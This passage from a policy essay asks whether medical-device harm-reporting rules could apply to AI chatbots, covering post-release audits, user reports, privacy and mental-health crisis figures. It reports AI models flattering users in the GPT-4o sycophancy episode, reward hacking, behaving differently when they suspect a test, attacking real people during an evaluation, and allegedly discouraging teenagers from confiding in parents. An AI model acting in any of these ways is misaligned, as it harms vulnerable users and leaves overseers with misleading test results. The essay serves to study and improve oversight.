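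Replaying the conversation tests only the model, so it might prove that the chatbot malfunctioned without showing that a better reply would have kept the man out of hospital. A useful report would therefore rate separately how confident the investigators are that the system failed and how confident they are that the failure contributed to the harm.

Similar cases from other users would strengthen the evidence. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre usually wants more than one report before it identifies a safety signal. It judges a series of cases by the Bradford Hill criteria, a set of tests for causation from 1965. One test is whether more exposure goes with more harm. The result is hard to interpret for chatbots because people who are already unwell may use chatbots more.

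A developer can get a better test of a new version by releasing it to a random half of users first. Any difference in crises between the halves, beyond what chance would produce, would then be due to the version, and nobody would have to judge individual cases. But the developer would have to find out which users ended up in hospital, which its logs will rarely show.

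## Failures that nobody listed in advance

Counting crises in each half of a chatbot's users works only if somebody already knows to count crises. One of the main objections to copying the medical rules is that they rely on a list of likely failures. The maker of a device with one job can draw up that list before a trial, but a general-purpose model fails in ways that nobody has named, so rules designed for known types of failure would miss many of the failures that matter. Sidhu and colleagues support the claim about AI, noting that tests before release look for anticipated failures, while real use can produce others.

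"Unpredictable" can mean three things here:

- Nobody has thought of this type of failure.
- The type is known, but nobody can foresee the next case.
- The system's behaviour changes with its version or with the setting in which people use it.

Medical rules handle new types of failure and unforeseeable cases better than the objection suggests. They handle changing behaviour badly, even in medical devices.

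### A type of failure nobody has thought of

Device trials have ways to report failures that nobody listed in advance. The legal category of unanticipated adverse device effects covers failures missing from the trial plan, such as the stroke tool's swapped results. Under the CONSORT Harms guideline, authors should also report how they found harms they had not planned to look for.

Medicine doesn't have a complete list of possible failures for AI devices. Kale and colleagues write that researchers still don't clearly understand which harms they should try to detect in trials of these devices.

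The objection is still partly right. A category for unlisted failures is useful only if somebody recognises an event as a failure, which is harder when the person affected is pleased with the result.

This happened with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had these results before the release:

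- Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
- The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off.
- No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Staff monitored usage and other signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

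OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but the company had no test for it. Although this type of failure was known, the episode could still have counted as unanticipated under a device rule if it had caused serious harm that was worse or more frequent than the company had planned for.

More basically, the users' approval was a poor check because a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures it. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company then tried the new model on a small group of users and judged the results partly by the same kind of ratings. The stroke team, by contrast, can see that a patient has lost her speech whether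 or not she liked the software.

A small trial would also have missed rare harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose a week with the new version pushed one user in a million into a crisis. A trial with 100,000 users would probably have found no cases, while a week of use by all 500 million would have produced about 500.

A reporting deadline may not have helped, because OpenAI published its detailed account on 2 May, a week after it finished releasing the update, and a US device maker normally has 30 days to report. A rule that applied before the release might have been more useful, if it required OpenAI to record why it went ahead and what its testers had noticed, even if no test measured it. OpenAI has since promised to let such observations block a release even when the metrics look good.

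Developers can also search for unlisted failures before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method tried at OpenAI. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.

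The audit of GPT-5.1 found "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing what the trainers wanted. GPT-5.1 was already in use, so the result shows only that the audit could have caught the problem before release. The audit can also miss rare failures. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues set the detection threshold for new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. A failure just below that rate could still occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million conversations.

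### A known failure at an unknown moment

Doctors and regulators can make most of their decisions about pacemakers if they know roughly how often the devices fail and how badly, even though no cardiologist can predict whose will fail next and device regulation doesn't require anyone to. The same is true of a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, provided that its developer can estimate how often it does so.

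Williams and colleagues tested whether such estimates are possible before release. They used their simulated replies to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the real rates once each model was in use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. When a rate rose or fell by at least half as much again, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test that reused prompts known to have caused trouble. (The comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods could measure.)

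For GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, which by then was already a named failure on the list. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and real use, which better engineering could reduce.

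So a developer can often forecast a known failure well enough to plan for it, but it has to check the forecast after release.

### Behaviour that changes with the setting

Babic and colleagues describe three ways in which an AI device can get worse, or treat patients inconsistently, without anything breaking.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes. Suppose the stroke tool finds 95% of large clots and 70% of small ones. In its trial, half of the strokes came from large clots, so it found 82.5% of all strokes. At a new hospital, only a fifth of strokes come from large clots, so the same software finds 75%, even though it detects each kind of clot as well as before.

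In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. Suppose a program learned that 10% of patients with certain symptoms will need intensive care, and a better drug then cuts the true figure to 2%. Patients arrive with the same symptoms as before, so the program still estimates each patient's risk at 10%, and the hospital gives them beds that sicker people need.

Instability means that similar patients get very different results. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it. It would wrongly flag harmless moles more often in pale patients, even if two patients were alike in every way that matters medically. Computer scientists define stability as a limit on how quickly the output can change:

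|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two patients are, f gives each patient's result, and L is a fixed number. If L limits the change in estimated risk to 2 percentage points per year of age, two patients aged 60 and 61 who are otherwise identical can't get estimates of 20% and 70%. Detecting instability requires comparing at least two patients.

Chatbots have all three problems. One example of covariate shift is the growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI wrote after the sycophancy episode that it had seen less of a year earlier. A chatbot shows concept drift if it recommends a medicine after regulators have withdrawn it. It is unstable if it gives the correct dose when the question is spelled correctly but a wrong dose when the question contains a typo.

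None of these changes is an event that a doctor or user would report, so Babic and colleagues propose that makers of AI devices send the FDA an update every three months if something relevant has changed. The maker would say whether it had significantly updated the training data or substantially changed the conditions of use, and would report on performance, including comparisons of similar patients and results for different demographic groups. Babic and colleagues suggest that the FDA recommend the measures after consulting the industry.

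They acknowledge that "substantially" is vague and that the patient population can change without the manufacturer knowing. For the second problem, they also like having a label that lists whom the developer tested the device on. A label can't show a hospital that drift has happened. But if it lists only white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a clinic in California with many young black women as patients has reason to check the device first.

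Quarterly reports would suit general-purpose AI only if they separated results by version and date. Suppose an update raises the share of sycophantic replies from 1% to 10% for four days, until the developer withdraws it. If use is steady, the average for a 91-day quarter is about 1.4%, which looks like a minor fluctuation. Separating results by version alone may not be enough. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single model's period of use than between models, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

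### Approving changes in advance

A US device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes. The FDA reviews these changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without another review as long as it follows the plan.

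FDA guidance from 2024 recommends three parts. The maker of the stroke tool might write them as follows:

1. **The changes.** We will retrain the tool on scans from new models of scanner, up to four times a year.
2. **The method.** We will test each new version on 2,000 scans that we never use for training, and release it only if it finds at least 93% of large clots and does no more than 2 percentage points worse in any group of patients.
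3. **The effects.** Retraining could make the tool worse on older scanners, so we will test those separately.

If the company later wanted the tool to detect brain tumours, it would need a new review, because that is a different use.

Chatbot developers change their products in much the same way, but without a plan that a regulator has approved. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, its staff often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the sycophancy when combined. The FDA addresses this risk in its guidance by asking manufacturers to consider both the individual and combined effects of their changes.

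A plan of this kind might still have let the sycophantic update through. OpenAI tested the combined version, and it scored well. If the company had set its pass marks in advance, it would probably have based them on the tests it already had, none of which measured sycophancy. The only warning came from testers who couldn't put a number on their unease, and a fixed pass mark would have given them even less influence. A useful plan for a chatbot would need to let people stop a release for reasons it doesn't list.

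The requirement to stay within one intended use is also hard to transfer. Retraining a model on scans from new scanners is a narrow change with a fairly predictable effect, whereas making a model more helpful could affect every conversation. A developer could more easily write plans for particular functions, such as the feature that shows a crisis line number, and promise to retest each function before every update.

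Telling users about changes is the easiest part of device regulation to copy. When a manufacturer has a plan for changing a device, the FDA can require the plan to include the labelling needed to use the device safely as it changes, and a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as planned. OpenAI admitted that it didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes weren't detailed enough.

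### When a model suspects a test

The stroke tool works the same way in a trial as in ordinary use, although patients and doctors may behave differently because they know that researchers are watching. The tool's failure rate in a trial can still be misleading if the trial had the wrong patients or too few of them. Developers of general-purpose AI also have to consider that a model may detect a test and behave differently during it.

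In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. But if suspicion does affect behaviour, a failure rate from such a test mainly describes how the model behaves when it is suspicious. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't, and rarely suspect a test in ordinary use.

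| | In the test | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model suspects a test | 96% | 5% |
| Failure rate when it suspects a test | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate when it does not | 10% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | 1.4% | 9.6% |

The real failure rate is about seven times the 1.4% in the system card, and more runs would only make the 1.4% estimate more precise. The developer could report the unsuspicious runs separately, but there would be only 40 of them in every 1,000. Even if all 40 had no failures, the true rate among such runs could be as high as about 7%.

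A tentative experiment provides some evidence of an effect this large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days, and few real users would write such a line, so it shows that the model can respond to an obvious cue, but not how often it does so unprompted.

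Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effect differed in size and direction between models. It also cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of suspicion in the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. Suspicion is also hard to measure, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

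Anthropic tried to work around this by examining Mythos 5.2's internal states as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of audits, the investigators found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes this figure from the model's system card and complains that the card gives little or no information about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. The complaint is fair, because without that information a reader can't tell whether to adjust the card's failure rates up or down.

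The rates may need to come down in some cases, because suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a hacking test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think nobody was real. A developer that discarded those runs as artificial would lose evidence of what the model might do to real people.

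A test's failure rate can still be informative if the model is about as suspicious in the test as in real use. That should be the case when both have the same mix of tasks, because, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out, a strange or dangerous task may make a model suspicious wherever the task appears. The table's sevenfold error came from the gap between 96% and 5%, so a developer should try to measure that gap and close it.

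Simulated conversations can reveal some failures that nobody listed in advance. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in their simulations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. This makes the measured rates of everyday failures, such as sycophancy, more believable. Simulation helps less with rare, high-stakes failures, because developers have few real conversations to replay for tasks that people don't yet trust models to do.

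## Users who never enrolled in a trial

Replaying conversations shows what a chatbot would write, but not what happens to the person who reads it. In the stroke trial, doctors learn what happened to patients by checking on everyone they can reach after 90 days. Nobody has arranged to check on the people who use ChatGPT, who never agreed to be studied. Critics of the medical model can therefore object that its rules were designed for people who enroll in a trial, which AI users have not done.

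### What enrolment provides

When a patient joins a trial, the investigators get her consent, check that she meets the entry criteria and record her condition at the start. They ask about harms on fixed dates and keep in touch after treatment ends. They can compare her group with people who didn't get the product, and someone has a duty to act if she is in danger. Some kinds of report need more of these safeguards and records than others.

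| What enrolment provides | Urgent report during a trial | Harms section of a paper | Report on a product in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Screening | Helpful | Needed | Not needed |
| A baseline | Helpful | Needed for gradual harms | Helpful |
| Scheduled questions about harms | Helpful | Needed | Not needed |
| Follow-up | Helpful | Needed | Helpful |
| A comparison group | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
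| Someone with a duty to act | Needed | Helpful | Needed |

The objection weakens the harms section most, because users who never enrolled in a trial have no baseline assessment or follow-up. Researchers can't tell whether a user who is depressed in June was any happier in May, or whether a user who stops writing has recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

Enrolment in a trial doesn't guarantee that investigators will report harms. LabOnline's *Call for better reporting of harms in clinical trials* (2022) cites a review of 97 trials of psychological treatments for chronic back pain, of which only about 20% reported on adverse events. Some researchers say they don't collect this information because such treatments are low-risk. People who test chatbots could easily make the same assumption.

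### Patients with marketed devices did not enrol either

The main reply to the objection is that a patient whose scan goes through the stroke tool in its third year on sale isn't a trial participant either. She may not know the tool exists. If it swaps her result, the manufacturer must report the failure even if it has no consent from her, no baseline and no control group. On this view, the objection doesn't excuse developers from reporting individual failures, though it is a good reason not to expect a trial-style table of harms for a chatbot's ordinary users.

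A report on a product in use still depends on somebody noticing the failure and acting on it. The stroke tool has radiologists, nurses and a hospital with legal duties around it, but the man who stopped drinking his water has nobody like that. The doctors who admit him will treat his dehydration and his delusion, and they have no reason to ask about the chatbot unless he mentions it. Even if he does, no device rule requires the hospital to report it. Dominic Candido, a psychologist interviewed by Valley News (2026), points out that a therapist must act in the patient's best interests and an app has no such responsibility.

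Some medical devices, such as glucose monitors used at home, have the same weakness. The FDA's reports on AI devices include two deaths, which the manufacturer learned about because a spouse telephoned. But a spouse who would notice a glucose monitor may not know about a long conversation with a chatbot.

Some measures try to involve another person when people turn to AI for help. Vermont passed a law in June 2026 under which a licensed professional must check any mental health advice that AI produces before a patient sees it. Its sponsor told Valley News that it wasn't meant to regulate companies, so it probably does little for someone using ChatGPT at home. OpenAI planned to let users name trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). That could help users who have someone they are willing to name, but it would leave out some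 of the loneliest users.

Developers do have something that device makers lack. The maker of the stroke tool learns about a swapped result when a hospital calls, whereas a chatbot developer can have a record of every word on both sides. If it searches those records, it can find failures that no user has complained about. (This doesn't apply to models that people download and run on their own computers, where the developer has no logs at all.)

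### Therabot, a chatbot with staff on call

Two chatbots that people use for similar reasons illustrate the difference between a trial and a deployment. One is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide therapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them the chatbot and put 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could then use it without prompts for another four.

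The trial's registry entry, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, lists the questionnaires used to measure each participant's baseline. The trial excludes anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

Therabot users improved more than the waiting list in all three groups. Depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since people often volunteer for a trial when they feel worst.

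Staff monitored Therabot's users closely. If a user wrote about suicide, Therabot displayed a button that connected to emergency and crisis lines, and a member of the care team called or texted the user, according to Crisis Now. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Users sent about 26,000 messages, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000.

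Accounts of the monitoring differ. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed each message before Therabot sent it, but then it is hard to see why anyone had to correct 13 replies. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, personally monitored all the messages, which is more consistent with later corrections. The participants had agreed to the monitoring.

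Even in the Therabot trial, the comparison group is less useful for measuring harms than benefits. People on the waiting list filled in questionnaires but had no chatbot to write to, so staff couldn't see when they were having suicidal thoughts. The 15 interventions therefore can't be compared with a similar count from the waiting list, and they don't show whether Therabot made such thoughts more or less common.

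With only 106 people using the chatbot, the trial would probably also have missed a harm that affects one user in a thousand. And the people most likely to come to harm weren't supposed to be in it. The same is true of *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025), a trial of another chatbot, Woebot, with 160 adults. It screened out people with suicidal plans or recent attempts and did not follow anyone up after two weeks.

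Some Therabot users were disappointed when the trial ended, and the team now ends each study with a formal hand-off. As of August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research.

### ChatGPT, with 800 million users

ChatGPT has no such entry criteria. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of users who show signs of a crisis in a given week. The last column applies those shares to the 800 million weekly users reported in Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

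| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. OpenAI found more than a million people with such signs in one week. No trial could have produced these figures, and Therabot's investigators tried to exclude such people from theirs.

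The figures are rough, though. OpenAI explains that its detector has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and when the event is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the estimate. If 0.10% of users were planning suicide, and the detector caught 80% of them but also flagged 7 in every 10,000 other users, then out of a million users it would flag 800 correctly and about 700 wrongly. Unless OpenAI corrected for the errors, its estimate would be 0.15%, one and a half times the true rate.

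A weekly share also can't show how many people are affected in a year. If the same 1.2 million people were affected every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, and if they were different people each week, it would be 62 million. OpenAI could narrow this range by linking each account's data across weeks, which would be a crude form of follow-up.

By September 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share had stayed at 0.15%, 1.5 million people a week would be showing signs of suicidal planning. But the share may well have changed, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health,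 as had almost half of those in severe distress.

OpenAI can also estimate how often ChatGPT replies badly. It reported that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of substandard replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. But the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so in about a quarter of comparisons they disagreed on whether a reply had failed.

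The main missing information is what happened to the users afterwards. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* points out that, with so many people in crisis using chatbots, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbots do. If 800 million users had a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, 80,000 would die by suicide each year. If a chatbot caused 800 more deaths, the total would rise by 1%, and nobody could detect the rise without knowing very precisely what the total would otherwise have been.

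OpenAI couldn't read every message as the Dartmouth team did, but it might be able to review flagged users. In a small pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the user. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning each week, OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers. That is expensive but not absurd for a company of its size. It's much less clear what the reviewers should do next, since they wouldn't know who many of the users were, and plenty of users would be horrified to get a call.

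### The lawsuits

Much of what the public knows about individual cases comes from lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

The states rely on consumer protection law. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also say OpenAI misled people about how well it tests the product. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

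Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing information with parents, friends or the authorities. If this is true, the product makes the people best placed to report a harm less likely to hear of it.

A lawsuit can reveal details that OpenAI's percentages omit. A family may have the whole conversation and know what happened next, and a court can order a company to produce internal documents. Lawsuits can also force changes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

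But lawsuits are a poor way to estimate how often anything happens. The cases that reach court are mostly the worst ones, brought by families who found the logs and were able to find a lawyer. Lawsuits are also slow. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the state suits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that it's far from clear the current version is any less dangerous. If each case had been reported promptly, the report would have identified the version involved.

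### Reports from users

If no clinician is watching, users could report failures themselves. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system for this, which they developed alongside the similar ideas of Gailmard and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
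2. An administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns.
3. When the pattern meets a condition, the administrator acts.

The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital with an AI note-taker) or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer can withdraw a bad update the same day but may prefer to ignore the reports. An outsider can't change the system, though it can go to the press or to court.

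Dai and colleagues emphasize the second step most, and they compare two US systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in the Bureau's database. Officials who run the vaccine reporting system continually look for patterns in its reports. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed scattered cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the combined reports helped show that the extra risk appeared to be limited to younger men.

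Dai and colleagues see the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an accidental version of the same thing. So many people posted similar complaints on Twitter that OpenAI noticed, although the company also credits its internal monitoring. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those threads led to magazine articles but no comparable response from OpenAI. Dai and colleagues concede that delusions are harder to fix than a bad update. They suspect the format also mattered, because Reddit presented the cases as individual stories, while likes and retweets made the Twitter complaints look like a widespread fault.

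Combining reports is difficult because some groups report more readily than others. Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but send 12 of the first 40 reports of harm. If every group were harmed and reported at the same rate, teenagers would send about 4 reports, and chance would produce 12 or more only about once in 2,600 tries. But if teenagers were harmed at the same rate as adults and were three times as likely to report it, they would send about 10 of the 40, and 12 would not be unusual. Dai and colleagues describe one method that assumes a limit on how far reporting rates can differ and raises an alarm only when the gap is too big for that limit to explain. The method also accounts for repeated checks of the totals, but its results are only reliable if the assumed limit is accurate.

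Dai and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. People might flood the system with false reports, as they do when they organise to give a film or game bad reviews. Most users might never hear that they can report, or might not bother. A developer that runs the system can keep the findings to itself. Outside operators run out of money, and several earlier projects of this kind have disappeared. When Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of bad YouTube recommendations, YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

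Chatbot users may also fail to recognize that something has gone wrong. The man who believed his water was poisoned would not report the chatbot, because he thinks it was the only one who believed him. A report button under each reply would work well for a wrong dose or a rude answer but badly for a shared delusion. Dai and colleagues partly address this by letting friends and family report too. In one of their sample reports, a model has spent two weeks telling the writer's partner that they are a "chosen one". But a friend or relative may not have the conversation, so the developer would need to find it in its logs.

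### Privacy

Searching those logs raises problems of consent and privacy. The Therabot participants agreed that researchers would read their messages, and only approved researchers can see them. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, told Valley News that removing names isn't enough, because someone could probably still work out who the people were. The FDA can black out a patient's name in a report about a glucose monitor and lose very little information. In a chat log, identifying details such as a boss, a divorce or a town with one school are often the substance of the conversation.

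Developers can publish totals without exposing anyone, as OpenAI did. They can also let outsiders learn from real use without handing over transcripts. In August 2026 Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in crisis. Transluce made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude. It found that newer models respond much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle when suicide comes up in fiction or role-play.

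Neither approach is enough for a report on one serious case, where an investigator needs to see what the chatbot wrote. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could report the failure, the chatbot's version and the known outcome immediately, and share the transcript only if the user agrees, or the family if the user has died. Investigators would then get fewer transcripts than they want. But sharing transcripts without consent could be worse, because people who expect strangers to read their conversations may stop confiding in the chatbot, and then no one would learn that they were in danger.

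### People who never used the product

Some people harmed by AI have no account or log, and may not know that AI was involved. The states allege that ChatGPT helped users plan violent attacks, and the victims of those attacks may never have used it. A woman's face can appear in a deepfake video that someone else made. An applicant who is refused a loan sees only her own letter, so she can't tell whether an algorithm treats people like her worse than others.

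A trial would miss most of these people, since investigators follow only the participants. Post-market reporting can in principle reach more of them, and Dai and colleagues explicitly include people affected by someone else's use, such as loan applicants and the patients of doctors who use an AI note-taker. To reach them, the form has to accept reports from people who can't log in or supply a transcript. Those reports will be harder to check, but a developer can at least search its logs for the event, and a regulator can ask a bank how its algorithm treated other applicants.

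### Experiments on live products

Releasing an update to a random share of users first would give developers a comparison group, which is one of the things enrolment provides. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison on a small scale with volunteers, even for a general-purpose chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to an AI therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone.

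A developer can run much larger experiments than a university. Suppose an update raises the weekly share of users with signs of suicidal planning by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%. An experiment would need about 1.1 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A university could not realistically recruit that many, but the two groups together would be less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. Even then, a rise might not mean that the update made more users suicidal, because people might mention suicide more often to a version that responds more sympathetically.

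It is harder to say whether such experiments need consent. The Woebot investigators got approval from an ethics board and consent from every participant, as anyone testing an unapproved medical device on patients normally must. A company comparing two versions of a general chatbot usually faces no such requirement, because US rules on human research mainly cover studies that the government funds or that test products the FDA regulates. Clicking "accept" on terms of service is not informed consent in the medical sense.

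Requiring consent for every comparison between versions would be odd, because a company may release an update to all its users without asking any of them. If it needed consent to try the update on 1% first, it might skip the trial, expose everyone, and learn less. Consent matters more when the developer has a particular reason to think one version could hurt people, picks out users because they are vulnerable, or withholds a safeguard it already knows to work. In those cases the experiment adds a risk that ordinary use would not, and users should be able to refuse it. Children would also need a parent's agreement.

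The case for making harms reporting routine is much stronger, because users don't have to do anything. A developer that has run an experiment already knows how many people were in each group, what it measured and which version did worse. It could publish this information along with the harms it looked for and those it found by accident, much as the report of the stroke trial should. For the small test of the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to state in a harms section what it checked besides whether users liked the model.

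## Who must report, who checks, and what stays secret

If OpenAI published a harms section for every update it tested, it would do so voluntarily. The argument for compulsory reports starts from the premise that developers hold most of the evidence of failure and have reasons not to share it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data, then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. It said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to withhold evidence about risk.

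Outsiders find many failures without such access. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, though some were old events that the database's editors had only just processed. Families and their lawyers have uncovered others. The premise is therefore strongest for failures during testing and internal use, and for failure rates, which require a developer's logs to calculate. It is weaker for harms that happen in public.

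A company can also hold the evidence without fully understanding it. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company could therefore report everything it believed and still leave out a warning that an outsider would have given.

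### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer that reports a failure gives others information they can use against it. Lawyers for injured users can quote the report, newspapers can write about it, and competitors can learn how the model works or tell customers that their own models are safer.

Ranking companies by how many failures they report penalizes those that search hardest and rewards those that don't look. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 serious failures a year. One searches its logs, finds 400 and reports them all. The other waits for complaints, hears of 20 and reports those. Both have reported every failure they know of, but the one that searched looks 20 times as dangerous.

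The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can choose to sign, partly deals with this by requiring signatories to look for incidents. They must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This makes it hard for a company to claim it didn't know about a failure covered in the press. A regulator could go further and ask each company how it searched its own logs, much as trial authors who follow CONSORT Harms describe how they looked for harms. It could then start its inspections with the large companies that report very little.

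### Fines, inspections and whistleblowers

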